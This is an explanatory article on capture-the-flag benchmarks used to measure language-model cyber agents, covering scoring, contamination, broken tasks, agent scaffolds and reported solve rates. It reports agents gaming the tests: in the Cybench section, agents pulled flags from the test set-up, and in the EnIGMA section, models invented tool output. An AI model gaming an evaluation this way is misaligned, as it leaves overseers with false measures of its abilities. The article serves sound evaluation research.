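# Capture-the-flag benchmarks for language-model cyber agents, and the research projects tested and trained on them

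## What a capture-the-flag challenge is and how an agent is scored on one

A capture-the-flag (CTF) competition is a computer-security contest in which players solve puzzles to recover secret strings, called flags, and submit them for points. The name comes from the outdoor game. DEF CON, a security conference in the United States, has hosted a well-known contest since 1996, according to *CTF Events*, a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021). Universities, companies, volunteer clubs and governments now hold hundreds of others every year. Since 2023, researchers have also given the puzzles to language models to measure their skill at offensive security, which means finding weaknesses in software and using them to reach protected data.

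These studies test an agent, which is a language model connected to a program that lets it run commands on a computer. They test it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of challenges packaged so that software can start each one and check the answer. The benchmarks that recur are InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) attributes the popularity of CTF challenges to their clear task structure and machine-verifiable outcomes.

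AI developers report CTF results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) cites such documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments use CTF challenges too. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) cites tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and by OpenAI, which sorted challenges into high-school, university and professional levels. Both organisations wanted to estimate how much a model could help an attacker. Neither released its test set, so outsiders could not easily rerun the evaluations. The same scores also give some indication of how useful a model would be for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Academic researchers mostly use CTF scores to compare models, agent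 programs and training methods. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gathered 81 papers on agents for penetration testing and found that CTF platforms, which began as test sites, are now used for training as well.

### Challenges, flags and write-ups

CTF contests come in two main formats. In an attack-defence contest, teams fight for control of a set of vulnerable servers, patching the ones they hold while breaking into others. In a Jeopardy contest, each team works through a list of separate puzzles in roughly any order. Janse van Rensburg and Baker studied 22 notable events closely and analysed a set of 879 statistically, and found the Jeopardy format typical. This format also suits a benchmark better, because each challenge consists only of files to download, a server to contact, or both, and no opponent can change it while the player works.

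Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe six common categories, and Janse van Rensburg and Baker describe much the same ones, with the players' own short names:

| Category | What the player gets | What the player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (crypto) | An encrypted message, or a service that uses a cipher badly | Find the flaw and recover the message or the key |
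| Web (web) | A website with a security hole, often with a database behind it | Use the hole to make the site return the flag |
| Binary exploitation (pwn) | A program on a remote server, sometimes with its code | Use a memory error or a logic bug to reach protected data |
| Reverse engineering (rev) | A compiled program without its source code | Work out what the program does and extract the secret |
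| Forensics | A damaged file, a memory dump or a recording of network traffic | Identify the format and recover what it conceals |
| Miscellaneous (misc) | Almost anything, for instance the source code of a maze generator | Solve the puzzle, often with a short script |

Flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the contest's name followed by some text in curly brackets. The pattern lets players recognise when they have finished and lets organisers score automatically. The text in the brackets is either a random string, which players can't guess from a part of it, or a short phrase, often a joke about the solution. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that players can sometimes guess a phrase once they have part of it.

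After a contest, players publish write-ups, which are step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge. Some organisers reward good write-ups, and some award a prize only once the winning team has explained its solutions. CTFtime, a website that lists contests and ranks teams, also collects write-ups. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) took all the write-ups for their study, *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, from CTFtime. The archive is very useful to learners, but it creates a problem for anyone building a benchmark from past contests, because the solutions to many of the test questions are on the open web.

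### One attempt, step by step

Take a beginner's cryptography puzzle. Its author wrote a sentence, moved every letter three places along the alphabet, so that *a* became *d*, and saved the result in a text file:

`wkh iodj lv fwi{vkliw_edfn_wkuhh}`

This is a shift cipher, one of the oldest ways to disguise a message. The agent starts with a one-line description of the task, the flag's format, and access to a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where commands can't harm anything outside it.

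The model reads the description and proposes a command that lists the files. The surrounding program extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, a single file name. The model's next command prints the file's contents, which are the scrambled line. The model then writes a few lines of code that print the line under each of the 25 possible shifts. Only one result is readable: "the flag is ctf{shift_back_three}". The model submits "ctf{shift_back_three}", which matches the stored flag, so the attempt ends as a success.

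A scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues describe its cycle as act, execute, update. The model produces a response and an action from its memory, the scaffold executes the action, and the output goes into memory for the next round. The basic scaffold in Cybench keeps only the initial prompt and the last three rounds in memory, so by the tenth round the model no longer has the raw output of the second. It also prompts the model to write a reflection, a plan, a thought and a running log before every command. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so a CTF score measures the model and scaffold together.

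A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its commands and their outputs. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) represent the steps of a trajectory as an ordered list of actions, each paired with the observation that followed. They leave reasoning messages out of this list but keep them as evidence, since a flag may appear in the reasoning before it appears anywhere else.

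An agent that makes no progress could run forever, so every test sets a budget. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds per challenge. Lee and colleagues used a dollar cap: an attempt ends when the agent submits the correct flag, when the charges for using the model reach about $3, or when the agent gives up. Milner and colleagues set the same $3 limit and count any attempt that exceeds it as a failure. A turn cap gives every model the same number of rounds, whereas a dollar cap gives a cheap model many more rounds than an expensive one. Under either cap, an agent that was one command away from the flag scores the same as one that never understood the puzzle.

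### From a string match to a score

The grader in the example only compared the submitted flag with the true one. The agent would have received the same score if it had submitted the same flag without trying the 25 shifts. Xi and colleagues express this rule as a variable that equals 1 if the flags match and 0 otherwise.

An agent could also score 1 on the same puzzle without fully solving it. It would do so if its model's training had included the puzzle and it typed the flag from memory, if it found the flag in a write-up, or if it saw half of the phrase and guessed the rest. An agent that decoded the whole sentence but dropped a letter when copying the flag would score 0. Milner and colleagues list memory, retrieval and guessing among the routes to a correct flag that conventional scoring does not distinguish from a real solution.

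Scoring varies slightly between benchmarks. Cybench gives a 1 if the agent submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of a command, so the agent in the example would have passed one step earlier, when the readable sentence appeared on the screen. This is still a string match, but over more text. Xi and colleagues, who run a yearly contest for teams that use language models, also required complete logs, read them, and gave no points for a challenge if the log showed the right flag without the steps to support it. Reading logs takes people and time, and most benchmark papers report only the string match.

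The solve rate is the share of challenges for which the agent submitted the correct flag. On a benchmark of forty challenges, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points, so one lucky guess or broken server noticeably changes the rate. The solve rate also gives a warm-up puzzle the same weight as a very hard one. Contest organisers often avoid this by giving harder challenges more points, and Xi and colleagues weight their solve score the same way.

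Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may fail a challenge on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. Many papers therefore allow several attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt starts afresh and succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, so an agent with a one-in-five chance of success per attempt has a nearly even chance of at least one success in three attempts. Lee and colleagues measure pass@3 directly, by letting an agent try up to three times and recording a success if any try is correct.

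The formula applies to a single challenge, not to the average across a benchmark. Suppose one agent has a 0.2 chance of solving each of ten challenges, while another always solves two and never solves the rest. Both average a 20% solve rate on single attempts. Over three attempts, the first agent's rate rises to about 49%, while the second's stays at 20%. Extra attempts help on challenges that an agent solves occasionally, but not on those it lacks the skill to solve. Comparing a pass@1 result from one paper with a pass@3 result from another is therefore of little use in judging which agent is better. Differences in budgets and scaffolds cause the same problem, so *LLM agents security duality* treats published results as references within one benchmark, unsuitable for ranking across several.

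### Contamination and lookup

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways public write-ups can reach an agent: contamination, in which the model learned from text containing the challenges or their solutions before the test, and lookup, in which the agent finds a published flag or write-up online during the test and uses it.

A reader of the log can catch lookup, because the trajectory contains the search and the page's address. A sandbox without internet access prevents lookup, but it also blocks research that nobody regards as cheating. Human players search the web all the time to read about a type of weakness or find a tool's manual. In the cipher example, a ban on browsing would keep the agent from opening a write-up of that very puzzle, but also from reading an encyclopedia article on shift ciphers, which would be ordinary work.

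Contamination is harder to deal with because the knowledge is in the model itself, and changing the sandbox settings can't remove it. Sometimes it is visible because a flag appears in the model's reasoning before any command could have revealed it. But a model may have memorized only the method, in which case it runs the right commands in the right order and its log looks much like that of an unaided solution. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly rely on dates to judge whether a model could have seen a challenge. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues chose contests from 2022 to 2024 and compared each challenge's release date with the models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. This protection weakens over time because each new generation of models has a later cutoff, and its training data may include challenges that were new to the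 previous generation.

### Training on challenges

Fine-tuning means further training a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For CTF agents, these are usually successful trajectories. A strong model, called the teacher, attempts many challenges, and the researchers keep only the attempts that ended in a correct flag. They then train another model, often a smaller one, to predict the teacher's reasoning and commands piece by piece, given everything earlier in the trajectory. After enough examples, the trained model tends to list the files, read them and test a hypothesis as the teacher did. Xi and colleagues also mention a variant without a working sandbox, which uses write-ups and simulated sessions instead of recorded ones. Milner and colleagues object that trajectories are usually selected by the flag alone, so nobody examines how the teacher reached it before another model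 learns to copy the same steps.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts the challenges itself, a program computes a reward for each attempt, and the training procedure makes actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely. CTF challenges suit this method because the string match can serve as the reward. Suppose a model tries the cipher puzzle eight times and recovers the flag in three. In a common form of the method, training then makes the text of those three attempts more probable and that of the other five less probable. If all eight fail, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the puzzle, so the choice of difficulty matters a great deal. He et al. see this method as a move away from imitation and credit it with letting agents find attack strategies that nobody had documented. However, if a guessed or remembered flag earns a reward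 of 1, training reinforces the guessing or remembering.

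## InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, and the agent programs built around them

InterCode-CTF, from 2023, is the older of the two benchmarks, and Milner and colleagues describe it as the first interactive CTF environment for language agents. It began as an offshoot of *InterCode*, in which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) studied how much better models write ordinary code when they can run it, read the errors and try again. They built sandboxes from disposable containers, where an agent could do this with shell commands, database queries or Python. CTF puzzles suited the same setup, so the group added 100 of them from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's high-school-level contest and practice site. Each task has an instruction, accompanying files and a hidden flag.

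"High-school level" is a little misleading, since many picoCTF players solve few of the challenges. The 2024 contest had 46 challenges and nearly 7,000 participants. CTFAgent, the agent program from *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, solved 19 of the 46, enough to rank in the top 23.6% of teams.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) is harder than InterCode-CTF. Its challenges come from New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week (CSAW), whose contest draws over 3,000 students and professionals to its preliminary round. The team started with 568 challenges and had validated 200 by publication, all from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 125 come from qualifying rounds and 75 from the finals, where the puzzles are considerably more difficult. The agent sees only the files that human contestants received, not the source code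 or the flag.

The table breaks down the two sets by category and shows how many challenges GPT-4 solved in the first study of each. The NYU counts are calculated from the percentages that Shao and colleagues report.

| Category | InterCode-CTF tasks | Solved by GPT-4 (2023) | NYU CTF Bench challenges | Solved by GPT-4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 19 | 4 | 52 | 0 |
| Forensics | 15 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
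| Binary exploitation | 4 | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 7 | 51 | 5 |
| Web | 2 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| General skills or miscellaneous | 33 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 200 | 10 |

A third of the tasks in InterCode-CTF are in "general skills", picoCTF's category for introductory exercises such as navigating a file system. GPT-4 found 40 flags, half of them in this category. A fair number of tasks also involve reading small programs, but the set hardly tests web security or binary exploitation, which together account for only six points.

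Cryptography and reverse engineering make up just over half of NYU CTF Bench. In the cryptography challenges, the solver has to recognise a badly chosen key or a weak elliptic curve and then do the mathematics, often with an algebra package. In reverse engineering, the solver works from a compiled program without comments or design documents, which according to Shao and colleagues takes specialist knowledge and some guesswork. They acknowledge that the set has few forensics and web challenges. They also left out incident response, a category that simulates the investigation of a real attack, because such challenges are difficult to validate. Every challenge comes from one contest series, CSAW, so an agent's score partly reflects how well it handles the habits of CSAW's puzzle writers.

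Shao and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even so, GPT-4 solved 5% of the challenges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 about 4% each, and the two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA 3, none. In contest points, Claude 3 scored 1,500 on the 2022 finals, above the human median of 1,321, but zero in both 2023 rounds. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so Claude 3 may have found as few as three flags in the 2022 finals.

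### Tasks that do not work

Both sets consist of old contest material, and some of it no longer works. The first detailed list of problem tasks in InterCode-CTF came from Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) dropped 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve depended on internet resources that had disappeared, two required the agent to view an image, and one used website data that no longer matched the flag. The team also corrected a flag format and found two identical tasks, but kept both to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

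Other teams excluded different tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) leaves 10 tasks out of its results. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues repaired the tasks they could and excluded nine, seven because their servers no longer worked and two because they required images. Turtayev and colleagues say Google DeepMind used 81 tasks in its 2024 tests of Gemini 1.0, but their list of DeepMind's exclusions has 22 entries, which would leave 78. Papers that report results on "InterCode-CTF" therefore use at least five different sets of tasks. Some of these differences are reasonable, because picture puzzles are a fair test only for models that accept images.

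Zhuo and colleagues could not set up 8 of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Five of these were web challenges, which reduced that small category from 19 to 14. Lee and colleagues found 26 challenges that needed modification: 7 had inconsistencies in the local set-up, 9 lacked Docker files (the instructions for building a container), 5 had incomplete materials and 5 were misclassified. They count 210 challenges in the benchmark, while Shao and colleagues describe 200, and they kept 180 for their tests. Shao and colleagues had checked by hand that all 200 could run and had a solution. Lee and colleagues may have used a different version of the benchmark, or the first check may have missed some faults. The missing files look more like packaging errors than faults that developed over time.

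An agent scores zero on a broken task, however skilled it is. If it submits S correct flags on a set of N tasks, B of them broken, its published solve rate is S/N and its rate on the working tasks is S/(N − B). Without cheating, no agent can have a published rate above (N − B)/N. With 15 broken tasks in 100, a perfect agent would score 85%, and a reader might mistake the missing 15 points for a limit of the model.

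Changing the denominator affects low scores less. An agent with 27 flags on the NYU set has a solve rate of 13.5% out of 200 and 14.1% out of 192, a difference too small to matter. On InterCode-CTF, where scores are higher, a smaller denominator can make it look as if agents have improved. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in the original study. When Turtayev and colleagues reran it with a similar agent program on their 85 tasks, it again solved 40, so its rate rose from 40% to 47%.

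Converting one paper's score to another paper's task list requires knowing which tasks the agent solved. Removing a task whose server is dead can lower the agent's solved count as well as the total, because an agent sometimes remembers or guesses the right flag. Turtayev and colleagues published the outcome of every task for three versions of their agent.

### EnIGMA and D-CIPHER

Researchers also tested more elaborate scaffolds on the same benchmarks. Two of these scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, appear in much of the later work and address the weaknesses of a simple agent in different ways.

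Several important security tools do not fit a basic scaffold's cycle of one command and one output. A debugger, which pauses a program so that its user can inspect the memory, keeps waiting for the next instruction, and so does an open connection to a challenge server. EnIGMA, which Talor Abramovich and colleagues published in September 2024, adds what they call interactive agent tools, commands that let the model open a debugging session or server connection, send it one line at a time, read each response and close it. Zhuo and colleagues, who adapted EnIGMA for their own experiments, also list commands for translating a compiled program back into something like source code, and a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time. A second language model summarises long outputs so that they do not fill the first model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

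EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 InterCode tasks. On NYU CTF Bench it solved 13.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.5% with GPT-4o and 7.0% with GPT-4 Turbo, under a cap of $3 per challenge.

Abramovich and colleagues also looked into contamination, which they call leakage, and reported that models sometimes invent a tool's output and continue as if it were real, a behaviour they named soliloquizing. This matters for scoring because a model that has memorized a flag can invent a session that ends in the correct string, and the string match will accept it. Turtayev and colleagues consider the evidence on contamination inconclusive, both in the EnIGMA paper and in their own.

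D-CIPHER divides the work among several agents. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, argue that a single agent loses sight of the overall problem as its history fills up with failed commands and long outputs, and they point out that human teams share out a challenge among specialists. Their system works in the following order:

1. An auto-prompter explores the challenge for up to 5 rounds and writes a prompt that describes the problem and suggests an approach.
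2. A planner receives this prompt, looks around for itself, makes a plan and delegates one task.
3. An executor carries out the task, with up to 100 rounds to do so. It starts with an empty history, sees only its last five commands and outputs in full, and hands back a summary.
4. The planner reads the summary, revises the plan and delegates the next task to a new executor, until it submits the correct flag, gives up or reaches a limit.

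The agents share a budget of $3. The planner can run commands, but it has no tools for creating files or taking programs apart, which keeps it from trying to solve everything alone. In one forensics challenge, the file contained seemingly random numbers that supposedly encoded a QR code. The planner had another agent examine the file, read two short summaries, and then delegated the conversion of the numbers, so it didn't have to keep the raw numbers in its own history.

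With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench, against EnIGMA's 13.5%. Udeshi and colleagues tuned their design on 55 separate challenges and tested what each part contributed. Removing the planner lowered the rate to 14.0%, but removing the auto-prompter raised it to 22.0%, almost entirely because the system solved 11 binary exploitation challenges instead of 5. With GPT-4o, removing the auto-prompter lowered the rate from 10.5% to 9.5%. The abstract presents 22.0% on NYU CTF Bench and 22.5% on Cybench, a set of forty professional-level challenges, as results of one system, but the first comes from the version without the auto-prompter and the second from the version with it.

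Both systems look less impressive next to the plain agent program that came with NYU CTF Bench, which solved 13.0% when Udeshi and colleagues reran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EnIGMA's published lead over this baseline is a single flag, 27 against 26. On another set of 50 challenges, from the training platform HackTheBox, the baseline solved 38% and EnIGMA 26%. The comparison with EnIGMA is not quite fair, because its figures come from its own paper, which first appeared a month before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Udeshi and colleagues used. Results listed under the same model name may therefore come from different versions of the model.

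D-CIPHER solved 11 more of the 200 challenges than EnIGMA (19.0% against 13.5%), a gap of 5.5 points that could well be luck. As a rough check, if the challenges are treated as independent draws, a solve rate p on n challenges has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 2.8 points for D-CIPHER, 2.4 for EnIGMA and about 3.7 for the difference between them, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Comparing the agents challenge by challenge would be more precise, and repeated runs would be better still. An outside rerun by Lee and colleagues put EnIGMA ahead.

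Udeshi and colleagues' results with other models also suggest that D-CIPHER's architecture accounts for only part of its performance. With GPT-4 Turbo, D-CIPHER solved 6.5%, slightly below EnIGMA's 7.0%. With LLaMA 3.1 405B it solved 3.0%, partly because the model kept getting tool-call syntax wrong. When the team kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as planner but used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as executor, the rate fell from 19.0% to 13.0%.

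### What a plain agent achieved on InterCode-CTF

Turtayev and colleagues doubted that agents needed specialized scaffolding. They took the basic loop from InterCode and improved it over a few weeks with well-known methods. They showed the model its full history, installed the software that earlier runs had tried to use, and had the model return commands in a fixed format so that fewer failed for trivial reasons. They prohibited text editors and interactive tools, the feature that distinguishes EnIGMA.

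The largest improvement came from ReAct, a prompting method from 2022 in which the model writes a thought before each action. The final agent used GPT-4o for thoughts and actions and had 30 turns. Once, before the twelfth turn, a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote a plan. The agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with up to five attempts at each. A more complicated design, which explored several lines of attack in parallel and kept the most promising, did no better.

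The paper compares this 95% with EnIGMA's 72%, but the first figure is out of 85 tasks and the second is out of 100. If none of EnIGMA's 72 flags came from the 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues dropped, its rate on the remaining 85 would be about 85%, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to between 10 and 11. The plain agent also had five attempts per task. The result still shows that interactive tools were unnecessary for most of InterCode-CTF. It provides little evidence about binary exploitation, where a debugger is most useful, because only one such task was left after the exclusions, and the paper's 100% for this category is based on that single task.

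Contamination could also have produced a result like this. The team suspected it because an earlier version of the agent, with GPT-3.5, occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. To check, the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which they took to mean that those flags were easy to guess. Without those nine tasks, the final agent still solves at least 72 of 76, again about 95%. However, the test would not detect a model that remembered how to solve a task but not its flag. The researchers conclude that the training data of GPT models probably included part of the set, but that the gains from better agent design were still real.

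### One model, many scores

The Palisade study is useful mainly because it ran many combinations on the same 85 tasks. In the table, "original loop" means the InterCode design with 10 turns, and "improved agent" means the final design.

| Model | Scaffold and budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original loop, 1 attempt | 26 (31%) |
| GPT-4 | Original loop, 1 attempt | 40 (47%) |
| o1-preview | Original loop, 1 attempt | 49 (58%) |
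| GPT-4o | Original loop, 10 attempts | 43 (51%) |
| GPT-4 | Original loop, 10 attempts | 53 (62%) |
| GPT-4o mini, plan by o1-preview | Improved agent, 30 turns, 5 attempts | 71 (84%) |
| GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | Improved agent, 10 turns, 5 attempts | 77 (91%) |
| GPT-4o, plan by GPT-4o | Improved agent, 30 turns, 5 attempts | 79 (93%) |
| GPT-4o, plan by o1-preview | Improved agent, 30 turns, 5 attempts | 81 (95%) |

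GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in one setting and 79 in another, without help from any other model. Extra attempts account for part of the gain, since ten attempts in the original loop brought it to 43. The rest came from the scaffold and longer runs, with half as many attempts. The ranking of the models also changed with the setup. In the original loop, GPT-4 did much better than the newer GPT-4o, but the small GPT-4o mini, in the improved agent and with a plan from o1-preview, solved more tasks than GPT-4 did in ten attempts.

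Changing the model matters just as much as changing the agent program. The plain NYU program solved 5% of NYU CTF Bench with GPT-4 in early 2024, where a challenge counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Within about a year, the same program solved 13.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The same budget limit affects models differently. In D-CIPHER's runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often stopped because it had spent its $3, whereas the other models mostly gave up first. A higher cap would have made little difference to the others. It might have helped Claude, though perhaps not much, since the challenges Claude solved generally took fewer rounds than those it failed. Zhuo and colleagues avoided the dependence on price by replacing EnIGMA's $3 limit with a cap of 40 turns. Because a score depends on the model, scaffold and budget together, a statement like "GPT-4o solves 31% of InterCode-CTF"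 is incomplete without the scaffold and budget.

For risk assessment, a low score from a basic scaffold is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and nobody knows in advance how far below the true level it lies. In March 2024, DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, which looked like evidence of weak hacking skills. By December, a small team had reached 95% with off-the-shelf models and modest engineering. Gemini 1.0 may have been weaker than GPT-4o, but Turtayev and colleagues argue that earlier studies had also failed to draw out what the models could do.

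The figures from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated at the end of 2024, and it no longer separates strong models. It is still useful for small ones, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test models that people can run on their own machines. NYU CTF Bench has lasted longer. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper, the best pairing, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, solved 19.4% in up to three attempts. But the models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed, so these percentages don't show the limit of what agents can do in October 2026.

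## Cybench: forty professional challenges and how they stopped separating models

Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench to stay relevant for years. They published it in 2024 with 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. Some of the challenges had taken the best human teams hours to solve. Less than two years later, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its newest model succeeded on the first attempt at nearly all the tasks it tried, and called the benchmark saturated.

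Sixteen of the 40 tasks are cryptography, eight web, six reverse engineering, four forensics, four miscellaneous and two binary exploitation. A Cybench score therefore depends heavily on cryptography and measures little of an agent's ability to exploit memory errors. The team wrote a solution script for every task, and an automated check runs it to confirm that the task can be built and solved, which guards against the broken tasks found in the older sets. The researchers also watched their agents' runs and twice caught one taking the flag from the test set-up instead of solving the puzzle, once by entering the server's container and once by reading a flag left in a cache, and they closed both routes.

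Most agents of 2024 would have scored zero on most of these tasks, so their scores would not have shown which agent came closest. Each task therefore has subtasks, which are questions with short answers that lead up to the flag. In MOTP, a web challenge about a login page with several one-time passwords, the agent has to name the file that contains the account credentials, then the file with the flaw, then two details of the flaw, and finally submit the flag. It gets five rounds and one answer per question. In one run, GPT-4o missed the second question and answered the other four correctly, including the flag.

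Cybench reports three scores. Unguided performance is the solve rate without subtasks. Subtask-guided performance counts only the final flag, but the agent has seen the earlier questions. GPT-4o's run scores 1 on this measure because it captured the flag. Subtask performance is the fraction of questions answered correctly, which is 4/5 for the same run. The guided scores need careful interpretation because the agent can learn what to look for from a question about which file contains the flaw.

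### Difficulty in minutes

Zhang and colleagues measured each challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the contest took to solve it. Teams have good reason to hurry because the first solve brings extra points, prizes or prestige. Contest organisers usually assign a challenge's points before anyone has tried it, so the points reflect their opinion of its difficulty. First solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the tasks are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

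The four contests did not record these times in the same way:

| Contest | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the contest |
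| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Organisers' manual announcements, partly estimated |

### Results in 2024

The first study tested eight models in the basic scaffold, with one attempt per task and 15 rounds for unguided runs.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
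| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The best unguided result is seven tasks out of 40, and the worst is two. A different model leads on each score, partly because some models answer more often than others. GPT-4o and o1-preview were right about equally often when they answered a subtask (58% and 60%), but GPT-4o answered only 49% of the subtasks and o1-preview answered 78%. Partial credit therefore depends on whether a model answers within five rounds, as well as on whether it understands the problem.

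No unguided agent solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Of the tasks at or below 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. With subtasks, GPT-4o also solved MOTP, which has a first solve time of 52 minutes. The longest first solve time of any task solved in the study was 2 hours and 3 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved that task with subtasks, three attempts and a scaffold that let it type into a continuously open terminal. The terminal raised Claude's unguided success rate over three attempts from 17.5% to 20.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10.0%, partly because GPT-4o repeatedly failed to end its commands with a new line.

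### What a first solve time leaves out

As a predictor of which tasks the 2024 agents would solve, human time did very well. Zhang and colleagues also tried it as a weight. If sᵢ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and tᵢ is the first solve time, the weighted score is

Σ sᵢ log₂(tᵢ) / Σ log₂(tᵢ)

When times are measured in minutes, an 11-minute task counts about 3.5 times as much as a 2-minute one, and the slowest task counts about 10.5 times as much. This weighting lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 8.4% but hardly changes the order of the models, because the agents that solved harder tasks also solved more tasks overall.

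First-solve time is a weaker measure of how much work a task involves, because it is the fastest time among all the teams and so depends on how many compete. Suppose one team in a thousand could solve some challenge within ten minutes. The chance that at least one team does so is about 99% among 4,493 teams (1 − 0.999⁴⁴⁹³) and about 39% among 500. The same puzzle would therefore probably look harder in the Hong Kong contest than at HackTheBox.

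First-solve times also measure elapsed time rather than work. When all challenges open at once, a team may leave one untouched for hours, and several members may work on another together. At HackTheBox, a team outside the eight that finished everything may have been faster on a particular task. MOTP's 52 minutes is an estimate. Organisers announced its first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, and the researchers assumed that the task had been released with the second wave, at the four-hour mark. MOTP, which appeared to break the 11-minute barrier in the main test, may therefore have been no harder than the rest.

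The 11 minutes is therefore the time an experienced team took to reach the first solve, not the time an ordinary security professional would need. Anthropic makes this distinction in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where it rates challenges with SOLVE, a scoring system from the testing lab Irregular. Each SOLVE level has a rough time for one person rather than for an experienced team's first solve, and anything under an hour and a half counts as easy.

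Models and people also find different tasks difficult. For example, two of the tasks Zhang and colleagues used are both rated 0 for difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the eight models overall, earned a third of the partial credit on one, a forensics puzzle about an email file. But Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model, earned full credit on the other, which required unpacking a compiled program.

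A fault in the test environment can make human solve time useless as a measure of difficulty. Robust CBC, a cryptography task, has the longest human solve time in the set, at 24 hours and 54 minutes, and in 2024 no model solved it even with subtasks. In 2026, all six models tested by Milner and colleagues recovered its flag, but only because the environment exposed it, and none carried out the intended attack.

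### From 17.5% to 100%

Later scores come largely from developers' system cards. For the Opus 4.6 card, from 2026, Anthropic used 37 of the 40 tasks, omitting three because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The model worked in a Linux environment with standard security tools, a code editor and a terminal that could manage several sessions. Over 30 attempts per task, its average pass@1 was 93% and its pass@30 was 100%.

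The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from later the same year, covers 35 Cybench tasks. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at each and succeeded every time, so its pass@1 was 100%. Anthropic also corrected its earlier results after finding that the grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong. The corrected pass@1 scores were 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6, each with 30 attempts per task.

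| Model | Pass@1 in the Opus 4.6 card | Pass@1 in the Mythos Preview card (35 tasks, regraded) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not listed | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% (37 tasks) | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not listed | 100% |

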